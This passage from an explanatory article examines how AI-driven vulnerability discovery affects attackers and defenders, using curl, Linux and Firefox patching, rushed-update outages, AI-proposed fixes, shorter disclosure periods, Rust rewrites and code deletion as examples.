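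Easier searching for exploits could leave defenders permanently better off. A fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, so attackers who knew about the flaw can no longer use it against them. Mozilla has moved Firefox's minor updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Canonical is moving its Linux kernel updates to a two-week cycle. Canonical also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, where it can do so safely, to give users some protection before the fix is ready. At the large firms with early access to Mythos Preview, fixes did not slow down even as disclosures doubled. If Torvalds is right about the peak, these firms and projects may end up with fewer flaws than before the wave and quicker ways of dealing with the next one.

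The same repairs can make things worse for people who can't install them. Curl runs in cars, printers and medical devices as well as on computers. When the curl project published 24 vulnerabilities in October, every device with an older copy that its maker no longer updates had up to 24 publicly known flaws. Most of them are minor, and many can't be reached on a given device. But each round of repairs adds to the list, and AI makes it easier to work out which flaws an attacker could use. Whether anyone attacks such a device still depends on whether the attack would be profitable.

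Whether cheap searching for exploits helps attackers or defenders depends mostly on the system. A browser that updates itself probably becomes safer, because its makers can fix flaws and deliver the fixes within days. An old infusion pump becomes less safe, because only an attacker can act on what the search finds. Ordinary companies whose staff install updates by hand fall in between, and how well they do depends on how much they can spend. A regional bank can't bring in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview finds, as Hendrix and Faler say Bank of America did.

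### The cost of hurrying

Companies usually test an update on a few machines for a few days before installing it on the rest. If they skip this step to get ahead of attackers, a faulty update can disable all of their machines at once. Whether to wait depends on whether an attack during those days is more likely to cause harm than the update itself. AI has raised the risk of an attack without reducing the risk from a faulty update.

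In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that the rush to install fixes was breaking things. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to work on flaws that AI had found, so hurried patching is a documented cause of one of the five. The others could easily be coincidence, since large systems fail for many reasons and people were looking for a pattern.

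### Testing the proposed remedies

If AI makes flaws easy to find, it might also make them easy to fix. Curl's experience partly supports this. Many of Anthropic's 45 findings came with a proposed fix, and the curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems within two weeks. Some of the proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Automatic tests can't replace that judgment yet, because some faulty fixes passed every test in Zhang and colleagues' study. One of Anthropic's findings included a recommended change that would have added a vulnerability to curl if nobody had checked it.

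Automatic repair therefore replaces some of the work of writing fixes with reviewing them. Curl now receives many more code contributions from people who use AI, and in 2026 it will include work from more authors than in any earlier year. Stenberg complained in an email of 24 October that some contributors don't seem to understand what their agent produced. Curl has limited each person to two open contributions at a time. The team could already write fixes quickly once it had confirmed a flaw, so tools that judge severity correctly would save more time. Stenberg finds AI weak at this, though he says human reporters are too.

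Another proposal is to shorten the period in which a finder keeps a flaw private while the maintainers prepare a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that this secrecy protects users less than it did, because agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. The growing number of duplicate reports also supports a shorter period, because every extra week of secrecy helps any attacker who has found the same flaw.

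But a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more people to fix flaws. By November, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. With a much shorter deadline, many of the rest would have been published before users had a fix to install. Even a finished fix may not have reached users by the time of disclosure, as happened with Copy Fail. Shorter periods make most sense for projects that can already write and deliver fixes quickly, and for minor flaws, where a leak does little harm. Curl's new policy fits the second case. It has run for only about six weeks, which is too short to tell whether attackers are using the information published under it.

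Memory-safe languages such as Rust would prevent a class of flaw from arising at all, so nobody would have to find it, judge it or install a fix. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities, or 17%. The share would be far higher in the C and C++ projects on Anthropic's dashboard, where 64 of 79 published flaws were memory errors. Anthropic chose to look for such errors, while curl receives reports of every kind, so the share for a typical C program is probably somewhere in between. These figures may also understate the benefit, because a count ignores severity. The most serious flaw that curl published in 2026 came from using memory after the program had released it, which Rust's ordinary rules prevent.

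AI has made the switch cheaper. In November, someone used agents to convert curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks, for a reported $8,600. During those weeks, Stenberg's team fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the copy has none of those fixes. He points out that the agents could work from decades of tests and documentation, and that maintaining a program for years is harder than writing it once. Xiao and colleagues recommend converting the most critical components first and adding defenses that block whole classes of exploit in the rest.

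Maintainers can also delete code. Linux's developers removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an early form of digital telephone line, which had accounted for dozens of CVEs. Curl has dropped an old login method and plans to remove other little-used features. Deleting a feature takes much less work than repairing it indefinitely, and the few people who still need it can stay on an old version, though they will also keep its flaws.
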